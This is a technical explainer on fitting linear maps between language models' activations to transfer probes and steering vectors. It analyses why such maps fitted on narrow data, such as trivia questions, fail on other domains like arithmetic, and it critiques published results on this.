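# How linear maps between language models' activations fail outside the data they were fitted on

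## What a cross-model activation map is and how probes and steering vectors pass through it

A cross-model activation map predicts one language model's internal state from another's when both process the same text. Nearly all researchers who work on these maps make them linear, so the map multiplies the first model's state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The maps are attractive because they could let researchers reuse tools across models. Researchers can read a concept from a model's internal state, or alter that state to encourage some behaviour, but each tool works only in the model it was built for. For example, someone who uses labelled examples to build a lie detector for one model has to start again for the next. A good map, fitted by running unlabelled texts through both models, would let the old detector work in the new model.

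A map's accuracy depends heavily on the texts used to fit it. People often fit a map on a few hundred texts of one kind, such as trivia questions, and a map that is accurate on new trivia questions can be very inaccurate on arithmetic.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write this as

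h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the vector at layer l and F_l is what the layer contributes. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token.

A probe is a linear function of an activation, w·h, used to score whether a concept is present, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. The simplest way to get either is to take the average activation over texts with the concept and subtract the average over texts without it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that this mean difference steers well but makes a mediocre probe. A better probe corrects the mean difference by giving less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker measured probes by AUROC, the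 probability that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance. The corrected probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

The source model is the one a probe or steering vector comes from, and the target model is the one we want to use it in. Copying the numbers directly from one to the other does not work. The models' activations may differ in width. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 8,192 numbers in each activation and Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048. Equal widths would hardly help, because each model starts training from its own random weights, so the two activation spaces have different bases and coordinate 17 in one has no particular connection to coordinate 17 in the other. The scale of activations is also arbitrary. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation has a length of about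 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

Researchers can pair the two models' activations without labeling any data by running the same list of texts through both models and recording one activation from each model for each text.

The experimenter still has to choose which layers and tokens to pair. Models differ in depth, so most groups match layers by relative depth, such as halfway up in both models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead fixed a layer in one model and chose the layer in the other whose activations correlated best with it on a small sample. Tokens are harder to match because different model families use different tokenizers, so the seventh token of a sentence may cover different text in each model. The usual solution is to use only the last token of each text, by which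 point both models have processed all of it, but this yields only one pair of activations per text. Chen and colleagues stayed within model families, so they could fit on every token. Sadeghi and Becker, who worked across families, got two pairs from each sentence by feeding in its first half and then the full sentence.

### Fitting the map

Write h_A for the source activation and h_B for the target activation on the same text. The map is

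h_B ≈ M h_A + b

with a matrix M and an offset b. The data rarely pin M down. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps on 70% of 817 questions, about 570 pairs. A matrix from 8,192 dimensions to 2,048 has nearly 17 million entries, and 570 pairs supply about 1.2 million equations, so infinitely many matrices fit perfectly. Ridge regression picks one of them by charging for large entries. It minimises

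Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + λ‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the fitting texts, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and λ sets how heavily they count. The solution has a closed form. Subtract from every activation its model's mean over the fitting texts, stack the results as the rows of X (source) and Y (target), and

Mᵀ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,  b = m_B − M m_A

where I is the identity matrix and m_A and m_B are the two means. The second formula deserves a look. The offset is whatever constant carries the average fitting text of one model onto the average fitting text of the other, so it depends directly on which texts went in.

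Armstrong and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. In the follow-up, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried eleven values between 0.001 and 100 and kept the one with the lowest error on texts left out of the fit one at a time. Both papers divide every activation by its length before fitting, which removes the differences in scale between models.

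The standard score for the fit is R², the share of variance in the target activations that the map explains:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² / Σ ‖h_B − h̄_B‖²

Here ĥ_B is the map's prediction and h̄_B is the mean target activation over the test texts. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always predicts the test mean scores 0. Worse maps score below 0, with no lower limit. A map can get every difference between texts right and still score far below 0 if all its predictions are off by the same large offset. It therefore helps to also compute an offset-corrected R², by subtracting the map's average error on the test domain before scoring.

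A stricter alternative to ridge allows M only to rotate or reflect the space, without stretching it. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it too has a closed form: take the singular value decomposition U S Vᵀ of the cross-covariance between target and source activations, discard S, and set M = U Vᵀ. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues compared the two methods over 20 pairs of models. Ridge averaged an R² of 0.34 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.26 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Rotation scored −0.56 and −1.29, worse than a ridge map fitted on shuffled activation pairs. They conclude that scaling and offset matter. But the low scores are partly due to how R² penalizes rotations, which cannot shrink their predictions when two models agree only loosely. For a single coordinate with equal spread in both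 models and a correlation of r, the unshrunk prediction has an R² of 2r − 1. At r = 0.4 that is −0.2, even though the prediction still carries information.

### Where the method comes from

In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) learned English and Spanish word vectors, each from text in that language alone, and noticed that the numbers one to five formed much the same pattern in both. They fitted a matrix by least squares on the 5,000 most frequent English words and their translations, then tested it on the next 1,000. With large training corpora, the right Spanish word was among the top five candidates 75% of the time. This rose to 90% when they skipped the words with the lowest-confidence translations, about half of the total. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) cast doubt on using a single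 matrix for all words. It fitted separate maps around different anchor words and found that the maps differed more the further apart the words were.

In computer vision, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) used a similar idea, joining the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another through a trained linear "stitching layer". If the hybrid classified as well as the originals, the two classifiers' early layers had captured equivalent information. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) returned to this method and found that stitched networks lost surprisingly little performance. A precursor for language models came from *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which learned a style control on one model's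 output word vectors and gave an explicit formula for moving it to another model.

Mapping between the residual streams of language models to transfer tools from one model to another became an active research topic in 2025. Chen and colleagues fitted such maps within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. Bello and colleagues stated the underlying assumption as the hypothesis that, if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) links some layer of one to some layer of the other for all inputs with the same coverage as the training data. A few hundred trivia questions fall far short of that coverage. Work from 2026 drops the shared tokenizer and pairs models from different companies.

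### Two transfer rules

A steering vector and a probe are both lists of numbers as long as an activation, but Sadeghi and Becker explain why applying M to the probe is wrong.

Take the steering vector first. It is a displacement: it moves the source activation from h_A to h_A + δ. The mapped activation then moves by

(M(h_A + δ) + b) − (M h_A + b) = M δ

so the vector goes forward through the matrix and the offset cancels. Sadeghi and Becker rescale Mδ to unit length afterwards, so that a given steering strength means the same thing for a transferred vector as for any other. If δ is a mean difference, one can equally well map the activations of all the texts that define it and take the difference of the mapped means. The answer is the same.

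A probe takes an activation in and gives a score out. In the target model the only activation available is h_B, and the probe w_A expects h_A. So the activation has to travel backwards, through a reverse map that the experimenter fits separately, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting,

w_A·h_A ≈ w_A·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀ w_A)·h_B + w_A·c

and the transferred probe is Nᵀ w_A, the transpose of the reverse matrix applied to the old probe. The leftover term w_A·c is the same for every text. It cannot change which of two texts scores higher, so AUROC ignores it. It does move the threshold: a probe that raised an alarm above a score of t in the source model should do so above t − w_A·c in the target. Get the reverse offset wrong and a probe with an excellent AUROC can flag everything, or nothing.

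The two rules can give very different directions. Suppose the target model's activations match the source's, except that the first of two coordinates is ten times larger. The source direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) as a steering vector and (0.1, 1) as a probe, which are about 79 degrees apart. The rules agree when the map is a pure rotation, which is one reason Sadeghi and Becker kept a Procrustes map as a control.

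N is not the inverse of M, and no inverse exists when the models have different widths. Even in one dimension, regressions fitted in opposite directions do not undo each other. If standardised values in the two models correlate at 0.7, the unpenalised slope is 0.7 in both directions, so a round trip multiplies every value by 0.49. To address this, Chen and colleagues trained the two maps together and penalised round trips that did not return to the starting point, while Sadeghi and Becker fitted each map separately.

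A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back, so transferring a sparse autoencoder requires both rules. Chen and colleagues carried the detecting directions through the reverse map, as for probes, and the writing directions through the forward map, as for steering vectors. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, and starting from a transferred one cut the computation for a Pythia model by 30 to 50% at high levels of explained variance.

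### Native tools and held-out domains

R² averages over every direction in the target space, weighted by how much the activations vary along it. A probe depends on one direction. A map with an R² of 0.5 might preserve that direction perfectly or lose it altogether, so the more telling comparison is with a native probe or native steering vector, meaning one that somebody builds directly in the target model. For steering, Sadeghi and Becker divide the effect of the transferred vector by the effect of the native one. For probes they first subtract chance:

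(AUROC_transferred − 0.5) / (AUROC_native − 0.5)

This ratio overstates how well a probe transfers when the native probe is close to perfect, because AUROC changes little near 1 even when the separation between classes changes a lot. They also report d', the distance between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations, computed from AUROC assuming normally distributed scores. If AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.93, 90% of the above-chance AUROC remains but only 72% of d'.

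The native tool's performance is only an approximate upper bound, since a transferred probe can beat a poor native probe. The native tool also has to work. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong et al.) dropped Mistral-7B as a target for refusal steering because it refused only 9% of harmful requests without steering.

All of these scores depend on the test texts, and "held-out" can mean two very different things. An experimenter who shuffles 817 trivia questions, fits the map on 70% and tests it on the rest is using unseen texts of the same kind, so every test question resembles hundreds in the fitting data. A held-out domain is a subject, task, language or prompt format that the fitting data lack entirely, as when a map fitted on trivia has to predict activations on arithmetic. A change in the prompt's wording can be enough, so a question followed by a proposed answer may count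 as a new domain for a map fitted only on bare questions.

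## Why a map fitted on narrow data goes wrong elsewhere

A map fitted on trivia might fail on arithmetic for two reasons. The first is that one linear map may work for both domains, but trivia questions alone do not contain enough information to find it. Fitting on more varied texts would then fix the problem. The second is that there may be no single linear map that works for both, in which case more varied texts can only give a compromise that does worse on trivia than the original map. Both cases produce the same result on arithmetic, a low or negative R².

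### Directions the fitting texts leave out

Armstrong and colleagues fitted each map on 200 questions when they tested maps across domains. Once their mean is subtracted, 200 activations span at most 199 dimensions, while an activation of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 8,192. The activations used for fitting therefore don't vary at all in at least 7,993 directions, so they provide no information about what a change in those directions would do in the target model.

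Ridge regression sets the map's response to zero in all of these directions. To see why, choose perpendicular axes in the source space along which the fitting activations are uncorrelated, and let s² be the sum of the texts' squared deviations along one axis. Compared with an unpenalised fit, ridge multiplies the map's response along that axis by

s² / (s² + λ)

The fitted map keeps nearly all of its response along axes where the texts vary a lot. Along axes where the texts don't vary (s² = 0), the response is zero, because a nonzero entry in the matrix would increase the penalty without reducing the error on any text.

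The output is also limited, because every prediction is the average target activation plus a weighted sum of the 200 target deviations. A prediction can therefore differ from that average only in directions within the space those deviations span.

The map removes whatever part of a steering vector lies in the missing directions. This loss is easy to overlook if the experimenter rescales the mapped vector to unit length, as Sadeghi and Becker do. If the map keeps only a small part of the vector, rescaling stretches that part to unit length, and the experimenter steers strongly in a direction that may have little to do with the concept.

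For a probe, the ridge formula shows what goes wrong more directly. The transferred probe is Nᵀw_A, where N is the reverse map. Now let X hold the target activations of the fitting texts and Y the source activations, each with its mean subtracted. Then

Nᵀ w_A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ (Y w_A)

and Y w_A is just the list of scores that the source probe gives to the fitting texts, up to a constant. So transferring a probe through a ridge map is the same as scoring the fitting texts with the old probe and then training a new probe in the target model, by ridge regression, to reproduce those scores. Suppose the probe is a lie detector and the fitting texts are bare trivia questions, with no answers. The texts contain no lies and no truths. The scores still vary a little, perhaps with topic or length, and the new probe will reproduce that variation as well as it can.

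Two coordinates are enough to show the problem in full. Suppose we want to predict one coordinate y of the target activation from two source coordinates, and the true relation, in every domain, is

y = x₁ + x₂

In the fitting data, however, x₂ always equals 0.5·x₁. Every fitting text then has y = 1.5·x₁, so any weights with w₁ + 0.5·w₂ = 1.5 fit perfectly, including the true weights (1, 1) as well as (1.5, 0) and (0, 3). Ridge with a very small λ gives the weights with the smallest sum of squares of these, (1.2, 0.6). Their squares sum to 1.8, compared with 2 for the true weights.

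This map is exact on every text in the fitting domain, including unseen ones, so a random train/test split gives an R² of 1. For a text from another domain with x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 1, the map predicts 1.2·(−0.5) + 0.6·1 = 0, but the true value is 0.5. The prediction is 0 because the input is at a right angle to the line that the fitting texts lie on. A linear map with the same two weights in every domain would be correct, but other maps fit the fitting data equally well.

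### Coordinates that move together

The same example shows the problem with correlated features. Since x₁ and x₂ always rise and fall together, the data don't determine how much each contributes to y. Similarly, most medical questions in a trivia set might also invite a misconception. A map fitted on that set could associate the medical topic with a change in the target model that the misconception caused. This does no harm until someone applies the map to medical questions that don't invite a misconception.

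Real features rarely move together perfectly. Suppose 200 fitting texts scatter around the line x₂ = 0.5·x₁ with a standard deviation of 0.02 perpendicular to it, and y contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 that nothing in the source model predicts. The data now vary in the perpendicular direction, but s² along it is only 200 × 0.02² = 0.08. The table shows the predictions from many repetitions of the fit for the input (−0.5, 1), whose true value is 0.5.

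| Ridge strength λ | Average prediction | Standard deviation across fits | Typical (root mean square) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

Without a penalty, the prediction is right on average but varies widely from one set of fitting texts to the next, because the fit estimates a slope from differences much smaller than the noise. A strong penalty removes this variation, but only by stopping the map from responding. The best penalty strength λ for this input is somewhere in between.

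The fitting domain gives almost no help in finding it, because texts there vary so little in this direction that even setting the response to zero raises the mean squared error by less than 0.0001, compared with 0.01 from noise alone. An experimenter who picks λ to minimize error on unseen texts from that domain is choosing it for the directions in which those texts vary. The same λ then applies to the directions that matter in another domain, whether or not it suits them.

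This applies even when λ is chosen carefully. Sadeghi and Becker chose it on 3,200 neutral texts held out from the fit. Their 12,800 fitting texts outnumber the several thousand dimensions of an activation, so probably few directions are missing entirely, but many may vary too little to give a reliable slope.

Armstrong and colleagues used a fixed λ of 0.1, which is large enough to matter because they scaled the activations to a length of 1. The squared deviations of 200 such activations add up to at most 200 across all directions, and to much less if the activations mostly point the same way. If their average had a length of 0.9, for example, the total would be 200 × (1 − 0.81) = 38, or about 0.19 per direction. A few directions usually account for most of the variance, so many of the rest would have an s² below 0.1, and ridge would more than halve their response.

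A map can also have a high R² and still make errors that affect probes. Sadeghi and Becker's corrected probes give extra weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary little. These directions often have low variance overall, so errors in them barely lower an R² that pools all coordinates.

### A different average activation in each domain

If every text in the fitting data ends in the same word or follows the same template, that word or template makes a constant contribution to the activation. The fit cannot link this contribution to any change in the source activation, so it goes into the offset.

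The offset, b = m_B − M m_A, is tied to the average fitting text. If the averages over a new domain are m′_A and m′_B, the map's average error there is

m′_B − (M m′_A + b) = (m′_B − m_B) − M (m′_A − m_A)

The first bracket is the change in the target model's average activation between the two domains, and the second is the same change for the source model. The offset is right in the new domain only if M maps the source model's change onto the target model's.

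A map fitted on trivia is unlikely to do this for arithmetic. Trivia questions differ from each other in topic, length and so on, but none is partway to being an arithmetic problem. So the direction from trivia to arithmetic is likely to lie mostly among the missing or nearly missing directions, and ridge shrinks the map's response to it. In the extreme case, M(m′_A − m_A) is zero, and the map's predictions for arithmetic problems are centred on the average trivia activation.

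The error does not show up in the fitting domain. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that a least-squares fit with an intercept has an average residual of zero over the population it was fitted to. Ridge has the same property on the fitting texts when the penalty excludes the offset, as it does in the formula used here. Unseen texts of the same kind have nearly the same average, so testing on them will not reveal the error either.

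### How R² becomes strongly negative

For any set of test texts, the mean squared error is the sum of two parts:

mean squared error = ‖average error‖² + variance of the error

Dividing by the variance of the target activations over the same texts gives

R² = offset-corrected R² − ‖average error‖² / target variance

Suppose a map has an offset-corrected R² of 0.30 on arithmetic, so it explains 30% of the variation between arithmetic problems, but the square of its average error is four times the target variance. Its R² is then 0.30 − 4 = −3.7, which makes the map look far worse than useless. Subtracting a single constant vector from its predictions would raise its R² to 0.30.

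An R² of −3.7 could equally come from an offset-corrected R² of −0.7 and a squared average error of three times the variance. The map would then get the differences wrong as well. Armstrong and colleagues measured an average R² of −3.83 when they moved maps from verbal questions to arithmetic, but that number alone does not distinguish the two cases.

R² depends on the target variance as much as on the error. If all the test texts follow one template and cover similar subjects, their activations form a tight cluster and the variance is small. The same average error then produces a much more negative R² than it would on a varied set of texts. In the example above, halving the target variance while keeping the average error the same and the offset-corrected R² at 0.30 would lower R² from −3.7 to −7.7.

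How R² combines the coordinates of an activation can matter even more. The formula above adds up the errors over all coordinates and divides by the total variance. Another common method computes a separate R² for each coordinate and takes the plain average. Consider two coordinates:

| | Target variance | Average error | Error variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 0.79 |
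| Coordinate 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.01 | −9 |

The pooled R² is 0.79 because the second coordinate contributes almost nothing to either total, but the plain average is about −4.1. So an average error of 0.3 in a coordinate that hardly varies can outweigh a good fit in the coordinate with nearly all the variance. Pooling has the opposite weakness, because a few coordinates with very large variance can determine the result. Armstrong and colleagues fitted their maps with scikit-learn, a software library whose standard R² function takes the plain average by default, but they do not say which version they report.

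### What an offset error damages

A wrong offset does not directly harm a steering vector, because the offset cancels, but it is often a sign of other problems. If M fails to map the shift between two domains correctly, it might also fail to map the steering vector, particularly if the concept separates those domains.

The reverse map's average error on the new domain, e, is the error that matters for a probe. It adds the same amount, w_A·e, to the score of every text in that domain, so it doesn't change how those texts rank against each other, but it can change the ranking when a test mixes domains. For example, if most of the lies in a test set come from dialogues and most of the true statements come from encyclopedia articles, an offset error on the dialogues would shift the lies' scores relative to those of the true statements. The AUROC could then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to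 lying.

A fixed threshold is more fragile because e shifts the scores while the threshold stays the same. The size of the shift depends only on the component of e along the probe, w_A. In a space of several thousand dimensions, even a very large e may be almost perpendicular to w_A, in which case the threshold remains usable despite a very poor R². Conversely, a small e that points along w_A hardly affects R² but shifts every score.

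The offset does the most damage when someone replaces an activation wholesale. Armstrong and colleagues did this to correct a small model's wrong answers with the help of a larger model. While the small model was generating an answer, they overwrote its activation with

(1 − α) h + α ĥ

where h is the small model's own activation, ĥ is the map's prediction from the larger model's activation, rescaled to the length of h, and α sets the strength. Here nothing cancels. The later layers receive the prediction with its offset error included, in proportion to α.

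The small models were sensitive to such replacement even when the offset suited the domain. On TruthfulQA the median best value of α was 0.5, and complete replacement often did worse than a partial blend. On arithmetic problems a value of 0.25 was best in 99.4% of configurations, and at 0.8 or above the intervention corrected no answers on average. An offset from the wrong domain is therefore unlikely to do better at high strength.

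### When no single linear map is right

In the cases so far, a single correct linear map exists, but the fitting data didn't determine it. The relation between two models' activations may instead be nonlinear, so that the best linear approximation varies across regions of the space.

Suppose a single coordinate follows y = x². If the fitting texts have x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6, with an R² of 0.94. If they have x spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, which is three times as steep. The line fitted on the first range gives predictions on the second that are too low by 1 on average. Its R² there is −0.77, and its offset-corrected R² is 0.55.

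The relation between x and y was the same in both ranges, and more data from the first range would not have helped. The high R² in the first range did not reveal the problem either, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow enough range. Fitting a linear map on narrow data therefore makes it look better justified than it is.

Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs are distributed differently in use than in fitting but the relation between input and output stays the same. It matters most when the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters reproduces the true relation. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, explain that the best linear fit depends on where the inputs fall when the true relation is nonlinear, but not when it is linear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that the intercept depends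 on the inputs just as the slope does, so a nonlinear relation can cause an offset error even when no directions are missing. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence on the inputs.

A classic remedy, from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, is to weight each fitting example by how common such inputs are in use, divided by how common they are in the fitting data. A misspecified model then fits best on the kinds of inputs it will be used on. If the model is correctly specified, the ordinary unweighted fit is optimal once there is enough data, and for samples of moderate size Shimodaira recommends weights between uniform weights and the full ratio. For a cross-model map fitted on trivia questions, weighting can emphasise the questions that most resemble arithmetic, but it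 can't make up for fitting data that contains nothing like arithmetic.

A correctly specified map can still fail under covariate shift. The results of Buja and colleagues assume that the inputs vary in every direction, with no coordinate an exact linear function of the others. The example with x₂ = 0.5·x₁ violates that assumption, and its linear model fails even though it is correctly specified. A map fitted on 200 texts in 8,192 dimensions also violates the assumption, because there are thousands of directions in which its inputs don't vary.

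Preprocessing can bend a relation that started out straight. Suppose the raw activations satisfy h_B = M h_A + b exactly, in every domain, and the experimenter then divides each activation by its length, as Armstrong and colleagues do. The normalised activations satisfy

h_B/‖h_B‖ = (‖h_A‖/‖h_B‖) · M (h_A/‖h_A‖) + b/‖h_B‖

The effective matrix and offset now both depend on the activations' lengths. If arithmetic problems produce longer activations than trivia questions in one of the models, the two domains will need different maps, though one map would have been enough for the raw activations.

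### Early evidence from word translation

Nakashole and Flauger's *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* provides the most direct early evidence that the best linear map varies from region to region. They mapped 300-dimensional word vectors from English to German. They picked seven anchor words and defined each one's neighbourhood as all the words whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it. They then fitted a separate matrix to each neighbourhood, using between 990 and 3,507 words, and another to all the neighbourhoods together. Each test used 500 further words from one neighbourhood and counted how often the right translation was among the top ten candidates.

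| Anchor word | Similarity to "multivitamins" | Map from "multivitamins" (%) | Map from all neighbourhoods (%) | Map from the word's own neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multivitamins | 1.00 | 68.2 | 58.3 | 68.2 |
| antibiotic | 0.60 | 67.3 | 61.1 | 72.7 |
| disease | 0.45 | 59.2 | 69.3 | 73.4 |
| blowflies | 0.33 | 28.4 | 71.4 | 73.2 |
| dinosaur | 0.24 | 14.7 | 63.2 | 77.1 |
| orchids | 0.19 | 19.3 | 73.7 | 78.0 |
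| copenhagen | 0.11 | 31.2 | 38.5 | 67.4 |

The map fitted around "multivitamins" works almost as well for words near "antibiotic", but it fails as the words get further away. The matrices fitted around each word also become less similar. When flattened into vectors, the matrices for "multivitamins" and "antibiotic" have a cosine similarity of 0.59, while those for "multivitamins" and "dinosaur" have a similarity of 0.14. Nakashole and Flauger conclude that the underlying relation is not linear.

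But the collapse of the "multivitamins" map is not enough to establish this. Every neighbourhood has more words than the vectors have dimensions, so its vectors can vary in every direction. They are tightly clustered, though, and vary very little in some directions. A map fitted there may be inaccurate in those directions even if one linear relation holds everywhere.

The map fitted on all neighbourhoods gives a better test of whether the geometry really differs, because its data includes words from every region. On words near "dinosaur", the "multivitamins" map scores 62.4 points below the local one. Fitting on all neighbourhoods recovers 48.5 of those points, leaving a gap of 13.9. By this rough estimate, most of the failure comes from what was missing in the narrow data, and about a fifth could reflect a real difference in geometry. For "blowflies" and "orchids", the remaining gaps are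 only 1.8 and 4.3 points.

Nakashole and Flauger found a similar pattern when they repeated the procedure for English to Portuguese and English to Swedish, with seven new anchor words each. In four of these fourteen neighbourhoods, the map fitted on all the data did slightly better than the local one, which should not happen often if the geometry differed much between neighbourhoods. Nearly all the large gaps are around names. The local map is better by 28 points around "giovannini", 24 around "gerardo" and 33 around "kristoffersen", much like the 29 points around "copenhagen" in German. So regions do seem to differ, but the difference is concentrated in an unusual part of the vocabulary, and many of the other neighbourhoods could share one map with little loss.

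Even these gaps may overstate the curvature. The word-translation maps consist of a matrix with no offset. If the true relation were one matrix plus one constant vector, each local matrix would have to approximate the constant for its own cluster of words. Matrices from different neighbourhoods would then differ, and each would fit its own neighbourhood better than the matrix fitted on all the words, even though a single map with an offset would be correct for every word.

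## Maps moved between verbal and arithmetic questions

The closest equivalent of the word-translation experiment for language-model activations is in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, which Armstrong and colleagues posted in March 2026 and published that October at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference. They fitted maps on trivia questions and tested them on school arithmetic, then did the reverse. Every map failed in the other domain, and they concluded that language models keep verbal and arithmetic reasoning in orthogonal parts of the activation space. That conclusion doesn't follow from the failures, which a later paper by largely the same group explains differently.

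### The experiment

Armstrong and colleagues paired each of five source models, or "teachers" (Llama-70B, Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-9B and Granite-8B), with each of four smaller target models, or "students" (Llama-1B, Qwen-1.5B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-Mini), making 20 pairs. They took each activation from the last token of a question, three-quarters of the way through each model. For each pair they fitted one ridge map on 200 TruthfulQA questions and another on 200 GSM8K questions, then tested both maps on 100 unseen questions from each domain.

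The table gives R² for each target model, averaged over the five source models.

| Target model | Within TruthfulQA | Within GSM8K | TruthfulQA to GSM8K | GSM8K to TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 0.378 | 0.211 | −2.634 | −1.131 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.398 | 0.225 | −8.053 | −3.020 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.307 | 0.302 | −2.785 | −1.210 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.291 | 0.285 | −1.854 | −1.556 |
| Mean of all 20 pairs | 0.343 | 0.256 | −3.831 | −1.729 |
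| Range over the 20 pairs | 0.278 to 0.446 | 0.176 to 0.351 | −8.170 to −1.807 | −3.227 to −1.081 |

The abstract gives a mean R² of −3.83 for both directions, but the paper's table gives −1.73 from arithmetic to trivia. The abstract also gives higher scores within each domain, 0.50 for trivia and 0.40 for arithmetic. These come from the paper's main experiment, which covered 16 combinations of layers and, for trivia, used about 570 fitting questions instead of 200. With the best combination of layers for each pair, R² on trivia is 0.62 to 0.68.

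### Why the target model matters so much

The scores depend almost entirely on the target model. When maps fitted on trivia are tested on arithmetic, the average scores for the five source models range only from −3.72 to −4.00, while those for the four target models range from −1.85 to −8.05.

An offset error would produce this pattern. In the extreme case, where a map predicts the average trivia activation for every arithmetic problem, its pooled R² is

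R² = −D² / V

where D is the distance between the target model's average activations in the two domains, and V is the variance of its activations on arithmetic. Nothing in this formula depends on the source model.

The formula would also explain why the scores are worse in one direction. D is the same in both directions, so only V changes. For Llama-1B, scores of −2.63 and −1.13 would mean that the variance of activations is about 2.3 times as large across trivia questions as across arithmetic problems. For Phi-3-Mini, the ratio would be 1.2. This is plausible, because GSM8K problems are all short stories about quantities, while TruthfulQA covers topics from health to law. But Armstrong and colleagues report neither these variances nor an offset-corrected R², so we can't check this explanation from their results.

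They also tested whether the failure depends on the choice of layers, using Mistral-7B as the source and Qwen-1.5B as the target. They tried four depths in each model, and R² was negative for all 16 combinations in both directions. For maps fitted on trivia and tested on arithmetic, R² was about −11.5 when the target layer was halfway through the model and about −3.1 when it was 90% of the way through. The choice of source layer made much less difference.

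Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a model builds domain-specific meaning in its middle layers, so errors introduced there corrupt all the later computation, while late errors have less computation left to affect. But errors couldn't spread in this experiment, because R² compares the predicted activation with the real one at a single layer, and nobody inserted the prediction into the model. A simpler possible explanation is that D² / V is larger in the middle of Qwen-1.5B than near its end. The other target models might show a different pattern across layers.

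### The controls

To check that the maps depend on real correspondences between the models, Armstrong and colleagues shuffled the target activations before fitting, pairing the source activation for one question with the target activation for another. R² within a domain fell to −0.22.

A shuffled map contains no useful information about how questions differ, but it scores only slightly below zero because its offset is still right for the domain. The maps moved to another domain scored far lower. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to "active geometric interference" between the domains, but a wrong offset would have the same effect. Fitting a shuffled map on trivia and testing it on arithmetic would be one way to separate the two explanations. If it also scored about −3.8, the low score would not depend on anything the real map had learned about the relation between the models.

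They also tried Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the matrix entries and sets many of them to exactly zero. Its R² was 0.01, compared with about 0.50 for ridge. A month later, *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) cited this as evidence that such maps need to be dense, with most entries nonzero.

The penalty may have been too strong, though. In the software they used, Lasso leaves an entry at zero unless the covariance it would help to explain is larger than the penalty, which was 0.0001. In an activation of length 1, a typical coordinate is about 0.016 if there are 4,096 coordinates and about 0.022 if there are 2,048. The covariance between two such coordinates would be at most about 0.00035, even if they were perfectly correlated, and would fall below the penalty at a correlation below 0.3. So as long as the correlations were modest, Lasso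 would have set most of the map to zero even if the true relation involved only a few coordinates.

The rotation-only maps had negative R² even within a domain, but rotations can do much better on other measures. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used rotations to align separately trained models of different languages and measured retrieval, which is how often a mapped activation was closest to its correct counterpart in the other model. At the best layers, retrieval was 98.1% for English and French and 98.7% for English and Russian, and it did not improve when the map could also stretch the space. A low R² for a rotation is therefore weak evidence that two models organise their activations differently.

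### Whether the domains are orthogonal

Armstrong and colleagues call their result a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If one patient can speak but not calculate, and another can calculate but not speak, the two abilities probably rely on different parts of the brain. The researchers argue that the maps show something similar, since each map works in one domain and fails in the other. They describe the orthogonality of the domains as a "universal geometric law".

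The analogy is weak because each map was fitted on only one domain. Two regressions fitted on different parts of the same curve can fail in the same way. In the earlier example of y = x², the line fitted between 0 and 1 had an R² of −0.77 between 1 and 2. The line fitted between 1 and 2 has an R² of −14.1 between 0 and 1. These failures resemble a double dissociation even though there is only one input coordinate, so the two ranges can't occupy orthogonal subspaces. The mean squared error is 1.34 in both cases, and the second R² is lower only because x² varies less between 0 and 1.

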